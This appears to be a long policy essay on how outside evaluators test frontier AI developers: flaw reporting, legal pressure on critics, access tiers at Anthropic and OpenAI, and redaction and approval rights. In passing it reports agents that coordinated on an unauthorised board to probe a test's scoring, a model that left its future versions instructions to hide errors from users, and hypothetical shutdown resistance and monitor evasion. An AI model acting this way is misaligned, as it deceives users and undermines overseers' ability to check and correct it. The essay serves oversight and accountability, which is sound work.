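Researchers who are safe from lawsuits still need somewhere to report the flaws they find. In 2025 Longpre and Appel presented a proposal by 34 authors, some of them from Google and Microsoft, for a reporting system like the one in software security. They said that many researchers never report flaws, or tell only one developer when several have the same problem.

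A tester would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, the steps to reproduce the flaw and any policy the flaw violates. Since a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, the tester would also record how often the bad answer appears. A failure in 40 of 100 attempts gives the developer more to investigate than a single screenshot, which might show a fluke.

The proposal also includes wording for a stronger safe harbor. A developer would promise not to take legal action unless it had evidence that the researcher had broken its published testing rules, so researchers would not have to prove their good intentions. Developers would also pay "flaw bounties" for reports of safety problems, as many already do for security holes. Chowdhury had tried a similar program at Twitter in 2021, offering prizes for finding bias in an algorithm that cropped photographs.

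The most useful addition may be a Disclosure Coordination Center, which would pass each report to every company affected and decide how long to wait before telling the public. The attack that Zou, Kolter and colleagues published in 2023 worked on several companies' chatbots, so a warning to OpenAI alone would have left the others exposed. The centre would also give an unknown researcher a better chance of being heard. But it could not make a developer fix anything, and by delaying publication, it would take on some of the control over findings that critics object to developers having.

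### Suspensions, lawsuits and subpoenas

Social media companies have cut off outside researchers who lacked such protection. In August 2021 Facebook disabled the accounts of researchers behind New York University's Ad Observatory, whose volunteers used a browser extension to record the political advertisements they saw. Facebook said the tool endangered users' privacy and cited its privacy settlement with the Federal Trade Commission. Two days later a commission official wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the settlement did not bar exceptions for research in the public interest, but Facebook kept the accounts closed.

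In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X accused the group of breaking its terms by collecting posts automatically and said the reports had driven away advertisers. Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the suit in March 2024, writing that it was about "punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed. American courts may therefore protect critics who have already published, but the New York researchers depended on Facebook for the accounts they needed to collect data.

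In the closest case in frontier AI, OpenAI subpoenaed both Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, and its general counsel, Nathan Calvin, in August 2025 (Krietzberg, 2025, *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*). OpenAI was in litigation with Elon Musk, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. According to an account quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI #15*, the company wanted documents about any role Musk had in founding Encode and any communications with him or Zuckerberg. Calvin said there were none and accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate Encode, which was then campaigning for California's SB 53.

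According to Field (2025), in *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*, a man arrived later that month with legal documents at the home of Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project. Johnston's organisation monitors AI companies and produced *The OpenAI Files*, a 50-page report on how OpenAI had changed. Particle News' *OpenAI's subpoenas draw backlash from nonprofits in Musk lawsuit*, a summary of press reports, counts at least seven nonprofits that received subpoenas, six of which had no part in the Musk lawsuit. Some of the requests were for information about donors. The groups denied that Musk had funded them, and some said insurers had turned them down because of the affair.

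Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied that the company was intimidating anyone. He said in The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* that OpenAI wanted to preserve evidence for the Musk case and to find out whether its critics had conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. He also said that having a sheriff deliver the subpoenas was standard procedure, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on it.

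His explanation is plausible for Encode, which had chosen to file a brief in the case. OpenAI's suspicion of Musk also seems genuine, since it asked two state attorneys general to investigate him in April 2026 (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Calls for Investigation Into Musk by California, Delaware*, 2026). It is harder to see why a lawsuit with Musk required the donor records of groups that had nothing to do with it. Whatever OpenAI intended, answering a demand that its lawyers could draft in an afternoon might take a one-person nonprofit weeks.

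### Invited and uninvited examiners compared

In July 2025, a month before the subpoenas, OpenAI had fixed two security flaws within one business day of hearing about them from CAISI, a tester it had invited. CAISI had found technical flaws that OpenAI wanted to fix anyway, while the nonprofits were criticising its plans to restructure or campaigning for laws. OpenAI might have reacted just as calmly to the same report from an uninvited tester, so the two cases don't show that an invitation determines how OpenAI treats outsiders.

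Some uninvited testers have done well. IBM worked with Buolamwini, and Kolter went on to chair OpenAI's safety committee. The angriest responses came when outsiders threatened a source of income or a corporate plan, such as Amazon's police contracts, X's advertising or OpenAI's restructuring. A handful of cases can't prove that these threats explain the difference. They are also the cases that made the news, which rarely covers a company that quietly fixes a problem after a stranger emails about it. The sample of invited evaluators is skewed too, because developers tend to invite people they expect to get on with.

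The comparison shows that a developer's good relations with METR or CAISI are poor evidence of how it will treat a critic it didn't choose. It also shows that uninvited examiners carry more of the risk, because they have no contract setting out what they may do. With a central record of flaw reports, researchers could make a much better comparison by checking whether developers take longer to fix the same kind of flaw when it is reported by someone they didn't invite.

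### What uninvited testers can get wrong

Developers can reply that people who see only a public product may misunderstand it. In 2018 the ACLU used Amazon's Rekognition to compare photographs of members of Congress with 25,000 police mugshots, and the software wrongly matched some of the members. According to GeekWire, Amazon's Wood objected that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold at 80 percent. A lower threshold produces more false matches, so the test was weak evidence of how the software would perform for a police force that followed Amazon's advice to set it higher, though it was a fair warning about a force that didn't. If the ACLU had worked with Amazon, they could have settled which threshold to use before the results were published.

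Uninvited testers can also cause harm. Someone who publishes a working attack on a chatbot's safeguards gives it to criminals as well as to the developer, and someone who collects data from a platform may expose other people's private information. The safe harbor proposals address this by protecting only testers who follow rules on disclosure and privacy. They can't prevent harm when a tester follows the rules badly or a company ignores a warning until the waiting period runs out.

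Nobody vets uninvited testers or their funders. Kwon's question about who pays OpenAI's critics was reasonable, even if a subpoena was a heavy-handed way to ask it. If METR has to disclose its ties to AI companies, a watchdog that campaigns against one should disclose whether a rival funds it. Uninvited testers can respond better to doubts about their findings, by publishing their methods. Wood could attack the 2019 audit in detail because Raji and Buolamwini had explained what they did, and readers could then judge his objections.

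Publishing methods does not help with systems that the public can't use. Gender Shades worked because IBM, Microsoft and Face++ sold the products that Buolamwini and Gebru wanted to test. No uninvited tester could have examined the agents that attacked Hugging Face before the attack, because OpenAI was running them internally.

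## How much outside evaluators are allowed to see

People who agree that outsiders should examine AI developers still disagree about how much those outsiders need to see. An uninvited tester sees what any customer sees, while METR's team at Anthropic can question engineers and use internal tools. If both reported that a model behaved well, METR's report would deserve more trust, and on some questions the uninvited tester's report would provide almost no evidence.

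Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues made the original argument for deeper access in *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024). With black-box access, a tester can only send a model questions and read its answers. Casper and colleagues argued that this gives testers little basis for predicting how the model will respond to other questions, and few clues about why it fails. They wanted auditors to also have white-box access, which lets them examine and alter the model's weights, and "outside-the-box" access, which covers the developer's code, training data, documents and internal test results.

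### What each grade of access lets an evaluator conclude

Suppose a developer claims that its new model never resists being shut down. An evaluator with an ordinary customer's account could give the model a long task, announce a shutdown halfway through, and see whether the model interferes. If it never interferes in 1,000 attempts, the evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.3%. But that result applies only to the version on sale and to situations like the test, and at that rate the model could still interfere up to 3,000 times if customers put it in that situation a million times. A single transcript of the model disabling its off switch, however, would refute the claim, so access to the public product is much better for disproving safety claims than for supporting them.

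Access to an early model gives evaluators a chance to find problems while the developer can still delay the release. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it had given outside assessors both early versions of its o3 model and the candidates for launch. OpenAI also said it later arranged outside tests of GPT-5 for autonomy, scheming, hacking and planning laboratory work. Evaluators need the launch version as well, because further training can change the model's behaviour. METR's predecessor never got the launch version of GPT-4.

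An evaluator learns more with access to the model's internals. The easiest part to read is the raw chain of thought, which might show the model noticing that a shutdown is a test. With the weights, the evaluator can also train the model a little further (fine-tuning). If this makes the model resist shutdown, the developer's safety training may have hidden that behaviour rather than removed it. The weights also let the evaluator calculate which changes to a prompt would push the model hardest towards misbehaving. Zou, Kolter and colleagues did this for their 2023 attack on chatbots, so they needed models with public weights.

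Some developers publish their weights, so outsiders can study those models' internals without permission. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen with "no company involvement". The evaluations of OpenAI and Anthropic models on the same list were all done through partnerships.

Training records help an evaluator interpret a good test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* reports an example from John Steidley of Palisade Research, an AI safety group. He said that only training data and logs could show whether a developer had trained a model to do well on a test of shutdown resistance. If it had, 1,000 clean results would be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere. The records can also reveal behaviour that a test of the finished model might miss. While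 training GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI found that the model had begun leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

An evaluator with access to staff and documents could learn about the company itself, including whether anyone monitors the agents it runs internally, whether a model has ever resisted shutdown there, and how staff responded. But documents record what the company believed or chose to write down, and employees may be mistaken or guarded, so the evaluator also needs logs to check what people say.

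An evaluator may have one kind of access without the others. METR has reviewed a chapter of an Anthropic risk report using only the company's internal version, which let it examine the argument but gave it no independent evidence about the model. Access also doesn't make up for poor methods. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter too, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

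### The investigation of the Hugging Face attack

The investigation that followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the best example of what access can achieve. OpenAI gave two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research access to find out how its agents had behaved and why.

The researchers were originally going to spend two days on site. They noticed gaps in the data and told OpenAI, and the investigation grew to six days over three visits, The Indian Express reported. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, so under the original plan they would have had to write their report from an incomplete record. They deserve credit for noticing the gaps, and OpenAI deserves some for inviting them back, which no law required.

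In a report published on 26 August, METR and Redwood found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They seemed mainly to want to understand how the test's scoring worked, rather than to steal the answers. Hugging Face could see that someone had broken in, but reaching this conclusion about their motive required the agents' messages and reasoning, which OpenAI held.

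To read every message and file during the visits, each of the three researchers would have had to get through nearly 4,000 a day. They wrote that they "had to heavily delegate our analysis to AI agents", whose judgement and reliability were much worse than a human researcher's. Greenblatt said that the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says this is "not exactly a complete study". Its parent organisation is suing OpenAI over copyright, but the criticism is fair. The investigation used OpenAI's own models, so the researchers were probably relying on models closely related to the systems they were investigating.

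OpenAI redacted non-public information from METR and Redwood's report. METR and Redwood also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had otherwise lost nothing important to their conclusions. They praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them, but admitted that their fear of deterring developers from inviting outsiders had influenced their drafting, editing and redactions.

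That admission is more troubling than the redactions, because readers can see where text was redacted but not which sentences the researchers softened. The researchers knew that other companies would be watching how the report treated OpenAI, so OpenAI didn't have to ask for softer wording. More access wouldn't remove this pressure, and might increase it by giving the evaluators more to lose. A law requiring companies to admit investigators would help, because a company could then no longer respond to a harsh report by refusing the next investigation.

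### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic grants access in three tiers, which it described on 15 October 2026. Evaluators in the first tier, such as SecureBio, investigate a narrow question and need approval to publish. According to Reuters, SecureBio has published a pilot review of Anthropic's previous risk report and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access after this review. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval.

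The third tier adds employee-like access. METR was the only evaluator in it when Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described the scheme. Accenture was not in it, and Anthropic had said in September that the details of what Accenture's evaluators would see were still being worked out.

Anthropic provides six METR researchers with computers and internal tools and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues who work on alignment, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The researchers do not have access to customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture.

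These exceptions are narrow, but each could matter. Without customer data, METR has to rely on Anthropic's account of how people misuse its models or how its agents fail when customers use them. Legal privilege protects a company's confidential exchanges with its lawyers. Companies often have lawyers lead the inquiry after a serious incident, so METR might not see some of the frankest documents about it. The exception for architecture would matter if a new design moved more of a model's reasoning into a form that people can't read, which would weaken any monitor that reads the chain of thought. METR might still notice the effect in its tests.

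The tiers let Anthropic get to know an evaluator before trusting it with secrets. They also give evaluators in the lower tiers a reason to please Anthropic, which decides who moves up. METR's criticism of Anthropic didn't keep it out of the top tier, but METR was already the best-known evaluator in the field. A less established evaluator might not risk criticizing Anthropic.

### OpenAI's four agreements

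A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four assessors. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, it described their access as "some of the same internal resources our researchers use".

Six people from Apollo Research have four months to test four claims about subversion. They will see the relevant code and datasets, and records of reinforcement learning that include the model's reasoning and rewards. They can also question saved versions of models from different points in training. UA.News reports that this access covers only the agreed claims and particular models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property, but it has promised not to withhold anything merely because it is unfavourable.

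OpenAI also chooses which employees Apollo Research may talk to, although Apollo Research can suggest names. If another employee approaches the assessors, the assessors must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*. OpenAI would therefore know about the conversation if an engineer went to the assessors with doubts about a safety test.

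METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including anything that OpenAI's tests and monitors missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitoring records. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope was "less expansive" than METR had proposed in October. METR had said that outsiders would ideally have access to code and infrastructure comparable to what an employee studying similar questions has. METR and OpenAI have also provisionally agreed on a second assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

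Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study OpenAI's internal alignment tests. It can use its own tools on a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI runs only internally, and see their raw chains of thought. It can also read selected tests, many transcripts and the documents in which OpenAI argues that its models are safe. If Transluce asks for more, OpenAI decides whether to provide it, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

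Goodfire's terms are the vaguest. Neither company has said publicly what Goodfire's "deep access" to OpenAI's models and systems includes or how long it will last.

### The agreements compared with the September pledge

Altman gave few details when he promised "employee-like access" in September, so the table uses Amodei's terms for the pledge.

| | September pledge | METR at Anthropic | OpenAI's four agreements |
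|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | "Ongoing" | No end date announced | Four months for Apollo Research and six weeks for Transluce; not announced for METR or Goodfire |
| Systems and documents | Like those of the company's own risk teams | Roughly like those of the risk teams, with three closed categories | Selected models, training runs and documents |
| Employees | Direct access | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague | Approved contacts for Apollo Research and Transluce; no internal Slack for anyone |
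| Subjects | Safety commitments, incidents, and alignment during training and in the finished model | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Mainly alignment, safeguards and monitoring during training and internal use |

OpenAI's agreements fall short of every part of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. She said interviews matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". She also objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack, where staff discuss their work. Assessors can only ask for documents they know exist, and Slack conversations are one of the likelier places to learn about them.

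Tomek Korbak, who had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outsiders investigating the Hugging Face attack, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. OpenAI had recently fired him and two other safety employees, so he may have a grievance, but he also knew better than most what outside investigators need. Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI's announcement cited the White House Accord but not Altman's pledge.

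OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads the company's work on outside assurance, said assessors were getting "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they mattered most for checking its safety claims.

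The critics are right that OpenAI's pilot with Transluce doesn't provide employee-like access, and Transluce says so in its own announcement. It is less clear that OpenAI is backing out, because the two plan a broader assessment in early 2027. A company might reasonably test the arrangement before opening more of its systems. But the lack of standards is a weak excuse for limiting access. Anthropic had no standards to follow either, and it gave METR more access. The AI Evaluator Forum, which sets conditions for outside evaluations, has also published a standard, AEF-1, which Transluce will use to report the conditions it worked under.

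OpenAI's approach has one advantage over Anthropic's in that several assessors get inside access at once. If Apollo Research and METR both look for misbehaviour in training and only one finds it, OpenAI and the public will learn something about the assessors' methods as well as the model.

### Secrets on both sides

Developers' strongest reason for restricting access is security. Each person with access to a model's weights is another person thieves can bribe or hack, and small nonprofits are easier to attack than large companies. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys to public models and later probed its public systems. METR believes that neither incident exposed sensitive information, but a developer could reasonably worry that attackers might steal a key to an unreleased model.

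Casper and colleagues addressed the worry about stolen model weights in 2024. They proposed that auditors could work with a model's internals through an interface that never gives them a copy, or on the developer's premises, with contracts to punish leaks. Embedded evaluators already work this way. METR's six people use Anthropic's own computers, and Anthropic employs thousands of others who might also leak something. The risk of stolen weights is therefore a poor reason to keep an embedded evaluator away from documents or Slack.

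Information that evaluators remember is harder to protect, because someone who learns how Anthropic trains its models can't forget it before visiting OpenAI. A company's Slack also mixes safety discussions with product plans and personal matters. OpenAI could open only the channels where staff discuss tests, monitoring and incidents. This would leave out what people say elsewhere, but it would give evaluators far more than a list of approved contacts.

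Evaluators want to hide their test questions from developers, just as developers want to hide their models from evaluators. Ben Bucknall, Robert Trager and Michael Osborne call this the problem of "mutual privacy" in *Ensuring Mutual Privacy Is Necessary for Effective External Evaluation of Proprietary AI Systems* (2025). If a developer sees the questions, it may train its model on them, deliberately or by accident, and the test then stops measuring anything useful. Bucknall and colleagues argue that current arrangements protect the evaluator's side especially badly.

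Cryptography and special hardware are two possible ways to test a model without the evaluator seeing the model or the developer seeing the test questions. In a cryptographic scheme, the developer and the evaluator could compute the score together, but the calculations are very slow for large models. Alternatively, the model could answer the questions inside a secure chip that releases only the score. This would be faster, but both sides would have to trust the chip's maker and the program running on it.

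Either method could let an outsider run a fixed test on a secret model without trusting the developer to leave the questions alone. Neither would have helped much with the Hugging Face attack, because the investigators had to read transcripts, notice gaps and change their questions as they went. Embedding suits that work but can reduce the evaluator's privacy. Transluce will use devices and infrastructure provided by OpenAI, so OpenAI may be able to see which tests Transluce runs and how.

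### Whether six people are enough

Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs, a security company, told Global Security Mag that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argued that giving evaluators the same access as employees also gives them an employee's volume of reports, records and test results, and that six people would spend most of their time keeping up. In his view, they would find real problems in the areas they reached and know little about the rest. John Strand, who owns another security firm, called the arrangement the best news he had seen all week. The two views are compatible, since six evaluators could be much better than none and still be too few. Krell and Strand both work in an industry that sells testing.

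Simple arithmetic supports Krell. If the team reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts, and 1% of all transcripts contain some kind of misbehaviour, the team has about a 95% chance of seeing at least one example. If the misbehaviour appears in one transcript in 10,000, the chance falls to about 3%. Dangerous behaviour may well be that rare, and a developer's agents can produce a vast number of transcripts.

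AI agents can search many more transcripts than people can, but Greenblatt's experience shows how unreliable these agents were in August 2026. Instead of sampling at random, evaluators can also look where trouble is likely, such as in runs where a monitor raised an alarm or a model did surprisingly well. They need the developer's employees to tell them where to look, so restrictions on talking to employees hurt a small team more than a large one.

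Six people therefore can't audit Anthropic in the sense of vouching for the whole company. They can check whether the company has good evidence for a few important claims, provided they choose the claims and say what they left out. Krell thinks the real test is whether Anthropic lets in more evaluators as its models become more capable. Neither Anthropic nor METR has announced a plan for that.

### What would settle the dispute

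How much access evaluators need is partly a scientific question. Developers could help answer it by planting a flaw in a model and giving several teams different levels of access. Anthropic tried this on a small scale in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only question the model, failed. This supports Casper's argument, but one model and four teams are not much evidence. Nobody has run a similar trial for access to staff and documents, the kind of access OpenAI and its critics disagree about most.

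A developer could test whether access matters by hiding a flaw in its monitoring procedures and asking two teams to look for it. One team could interview anyone and read Slack, while the other would get only approved contacts and selected documents. If both teams found the flaw equally often, OpenAI's restrictions would look harmless. If only the first team found it, OpenAI would have to explain why its assessors should work without that team's access.

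The assessments themselves will also provide evidence, since Transluce's list of refused requests will show whether OpenAI held back anything that affected the conclusions. The next serious incident at either company will be a harsher test, because investigators can check whether the warning signs were in material the embedded evaluators were free to read.

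## Who decides what is published and who may speak to evaluators

An evaluator who finds a problem inside a company can help the public only by reporting it. METR at Anthropic and Apollo Research at OpenAI publish their own conclusions, but both developers have kept some control over the evidence published with them. OpenAI also restricts what Apollo Research may repeat from conversations with staff. Even when an evaluator finds a problem, these controls may let the developer make it look smaller, or leave readers unable to judge how serious it is.

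### Redaction, approval and attestation

A redaction right lets a developer remove information from an evaluator's report before publication. The evaluator still writes the report and draws the conclusions. How redaction affects readers depends mainly on what the developer may remove and whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing.

An approval right is stronger than a redaction right, because the evaluator can't publish until the developer agrees. The developer can refuse, ask for changes or take months to answer. The two rights differ most when the developer does nothing, since the evaluator can then publish a fact under a redaction right but not under an approval right. Some arrangements require approval only for the evidence, as METR's did for its *Frontier Risk Report*.

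Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo Research can't publish information from discussions with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. The general protocol OpenAI published for embedded assessments also has a section on attestation, so the rule probably applies to its other assessors too.

To see how the rules work, suppose a developer promises to monitor everything its models do during training. An embedded evaluator learns from the logs that the monitor on the largest training run was off for nine days, during which the model took 400,000 actions that nobody reviewed. An engineer tells the evaluator that a manager ordered the monitor turned off because it was slowing the run. The evaluator concludes that the company broke its own safety policy.

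If the company could redact the report, it might remove the figures of nine days and 400,000 actions, arguing that a rival could use them to estimate the size of the run. Readers would learn that the company broke its policy, but not whether the lapse lasted minutes or days. If the evaluator could say that the missing figures were important to its conclusion, readers would know that the lapse was probably not trivial. If it couldn't mention the redaction, it might have to write that the monitor was off "for part of the run", and many readers would assume the lapse was brief.

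If the company had the right to approve the report, it could block it. More likely, it would offer to approve a version saying that monitoring "had some interruptions, which the company has addressed". That sentence might be true. The evaluator would have to choose between publishing that version and publishing nothing, and the company could wait until a newer model made the question look out of date.

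Under an attestation rule, the evaluator could still report the nine-day gap, because it can be proved from the logs, but would have only the engineer's word for the reason. If the company confirms the engineer's account, readers learn that a manager preferred speed to monitoring. If the company declines to confirm it, readers may assume that the monitor crashed. A crash would require a better alarm, but if a manager ordered the monitor switched off, that manager and the people above them should be questioned.

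Requiring the developer's approval to publish can also mislead readers who look at many reports together, even if each report is accurate. Suppose evaluators write six favourable reports and four unfavourable ones, and the developer approves all the favourable ones but only one of the others. Readers will see six favourable reports out of seven and think that the developer passes 86% of its reviews, when it passes 60%.

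Attestation has some merit, because an engineer may be wrong about why a manager did something, or may be repeating office gossip. A formal statement from the company is also worth more than an anonymous remark, because the company can't easily disown it later. But the company learns from a request for attestation that somebody talked, and if only four engineers knew about the monitor, it may soon work out who. A right to comment on the engineer's account before publication would let the company correct mistakes without letting it keep the account out of the report.

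### The negotiations of October 2026

Under the September pledges, outside evaluators would control their own findings. But two people familiar with the companies' talks with evaluators told Reuters that, as recently as 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish (Reuters, in The Indian Express). The companies feared that published findings would reveal trade secrets.

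Anthropic's position then changed quickly. One of Reuters' sources said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed. A week later, Anthropic announced that it could not veto METR's findings. The talks had progressed before Reuters published its story, so the story can't have caused that, though a reporter's questions might have helped. Evaluators had also been publicly pressing for better terms. More than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, had signed their open letter, which asked for independent control of findings and protection from retaliation.

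Anthropic told Reuters that the sources' description did not fit all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, criteria and conclusions, and decide what to publish. It reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while those evaluators learned how its models operate and built a working relationship with the company. OpenAI said it was not seeking the right to approve the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

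Neither company flatly denied the account. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, and OpenAI's reply would be accurate even if the company had sought approval over part of a report. But the only sources for the claim about 5 October are two unnamed people, and the "strict editorial control" they described could mean anything from a veto to a long list of redactions.

Reuters also saw a contract, with a company it did not name, that could bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Such clauses are normal in the technology industry, where a contractor has no reason to tell the public what it saw. In an evaluator's contract, the same wording can let the developer decide whether much of the report is published, because nearly everything an evaluator learns inside a developer is confidential.

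Anthropic's reason for treating newcomers differently is only partly convincing. An evaluator who has never worked with its systems may well misread a log or misunderstand a safeguard, but Anthropic could correct those mistakes by commenting on a draft. It needs the power to approve the draft only when the evaluator has heard the comments and still disagrees.

### The publication terms compared

The table sets out the terms on which evaluators publish, as a Reuters report on NDTV, Mowshowitz and Transluce describe them.

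| Evaluator | What the developer can do | What the evaluator can tell readers about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic, with employee-like access | Require narrowly defined redactions, but not veto findings on risks, incidents and practices | That it disagrees with a redaction, without revealing the content |
| Evaluators in Anthropic's first tier, such as SecureBio | Refuse approval to publish | Whatever Anthropic approves |
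| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence, but not because a finding is unfavourable; decline to attest to what staff said | How redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information; bar results about internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

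METR has the best terms, but they don't apply to all its work at Anthropic. In October it published a review of one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report under an agreement that would have let Anthropic veto publication. On 5 November it published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under terms that let Anthropic redact any non-public information. That power is much wider than the "narrowly defined" redactions announced three weeks earlier, perhaps because the two sides had agreed to the work on older terms. Readers therefore need to check the disclosure at the top of each METR report on Anthropic to see which terms applied.

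The November review shows that an evaluator can still publish unwelcome findings when the developer has a broad right to redact. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic allowed METR to publish that conclusion, as it had allowed METR's criticism of its February report. METR could also disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended heavily on the redacted material.

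The same review gave the public a rare chance to compare a developer's public and private wording. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions of Anthropic's August report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2 and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

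The public sentence was not false, since 1.97 is less than 2. But someone who read only it could have imagined a speed-up of 1.4 and would not have known that Anthropic was unsure. The public would probably never have learned of the difference without an outsider who had read both versions and could talk about them.

Brinsa complains that readers got METR's verdict without most of the evidence. Anthropic had said in October that evaluators would share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" with the public, so the heavy redactions were a loss by its own standard. McCandlish defends them on the grounds that the details would help other developers speed up. That may be right, but the redactions still prevent outside researchers from checking whether METR weighed the evidence well.

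Apollo Research faces a similar problem at OpenAI. Suppose it concludes that OpenAI's training rewarded a model for getting around its monitor, and OpenAI redacts the training tasks that prove it. OpenAI can't remove the conclusion, but it can say that Apollo Research misunderstood the tasks and release only those that support its side. Apollo Research can't show readers the redacted tasks in response. A fair contract would let the evaluator publish the relevant evidence whenever the developer publicly disputes a finding, or at least send it to a neutral expert.

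OpenAI agreed to let Apollo Research explain the conditions and limits of its work, which Apollo Research says was an essential part of the pilot. Under these "meta-transparency" rights, as Apollo Research calls them, it could report that OpenAI had declined ten attestations, for example, and OpenAI would have to explain itself to anyone who asked. This gives OpenAI a reason to attest to things it would rather not discuss. But the terms don't clearly let Apollo Research say what the unconfirmed information was, and doing so would defeat the purpose of the rule, so readers might learn only that an employee said something about monitoring that OpenAI would not confirm.

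The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models may matter more than any redaction. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will publish only about released models. If it finds that the internal model deceives its users far more often than the released ones, it can tell OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee but not the public. OpenAI has an obvious commercial reason for the ban, since publishing results about an unreleased model would reveal to competitors what it is about to sell. Yet OpenAI was using the agents internally when they attacked Hugging Face, so the ban covers the kind of use that led to its worst known incident. OpenAI could let Transluce publish the results once the model is on sale, or after a fixed period if it never is.

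### The July and August exercise at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's internal monitoring from 21 July to 11 August 2026. The test gave readers much less than any of the November agreements promise. The two researchers, one from each group, could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI's people accompanied them on site, and the devices they used never left the premises. The researchers found weaknesses, and OpenAI later told them it had fixed all those affecting its production safeguards, though they had not verified this.

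OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to give the public only a broad summary, and OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary as well. CNA reported that, unlike in some earlier evaluations, the two groups could not independently disclose the redactions. The groups said they expected more transparency in future evaluations.

Some of this secrecy was reasonable. A detailed account of how to get past a monitor could help attackers, and perhaps a misbehaving AI agent if the account ended up in its training data. OpenAI also needed time to make repairs. These concerns justify keeping the technical details out of the summary, but they don't explain why METR and Redwood couldn't say that OpenAI had removed a passage, or that the passage was important. A sentence such as "OpenAI removed two findings that affected our view of the overall risk" would have been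 very useful to other readers without helping an attacker.

The summary came out on 22 October, ten weeks after the exercise ended. It described the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, so the description was three months old when it was published. OpenAI was already expanding the system while the researchers were testing it.

OpenAI had been more open about the Hugging Face attack. METR and Redwood published their report on it in August and could tell readers how OpenAI's redactions and comments had affected the report. This may be because Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack and OpenAI needed an outside account that people would believe. Nobody outside the company was waiting for a report on its monitoring. If that explanation is right, developers will accept the most open terms after a public embarrassment, and evaluators will have the least bargaining power in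 routine work, where they have the best chance of preventing the next incident.

### The dismissal of Balesni, Korbak and Wang

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On 8 October 2026, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had fired the week before, went public with their accounts. Balesni and Korbak had both worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

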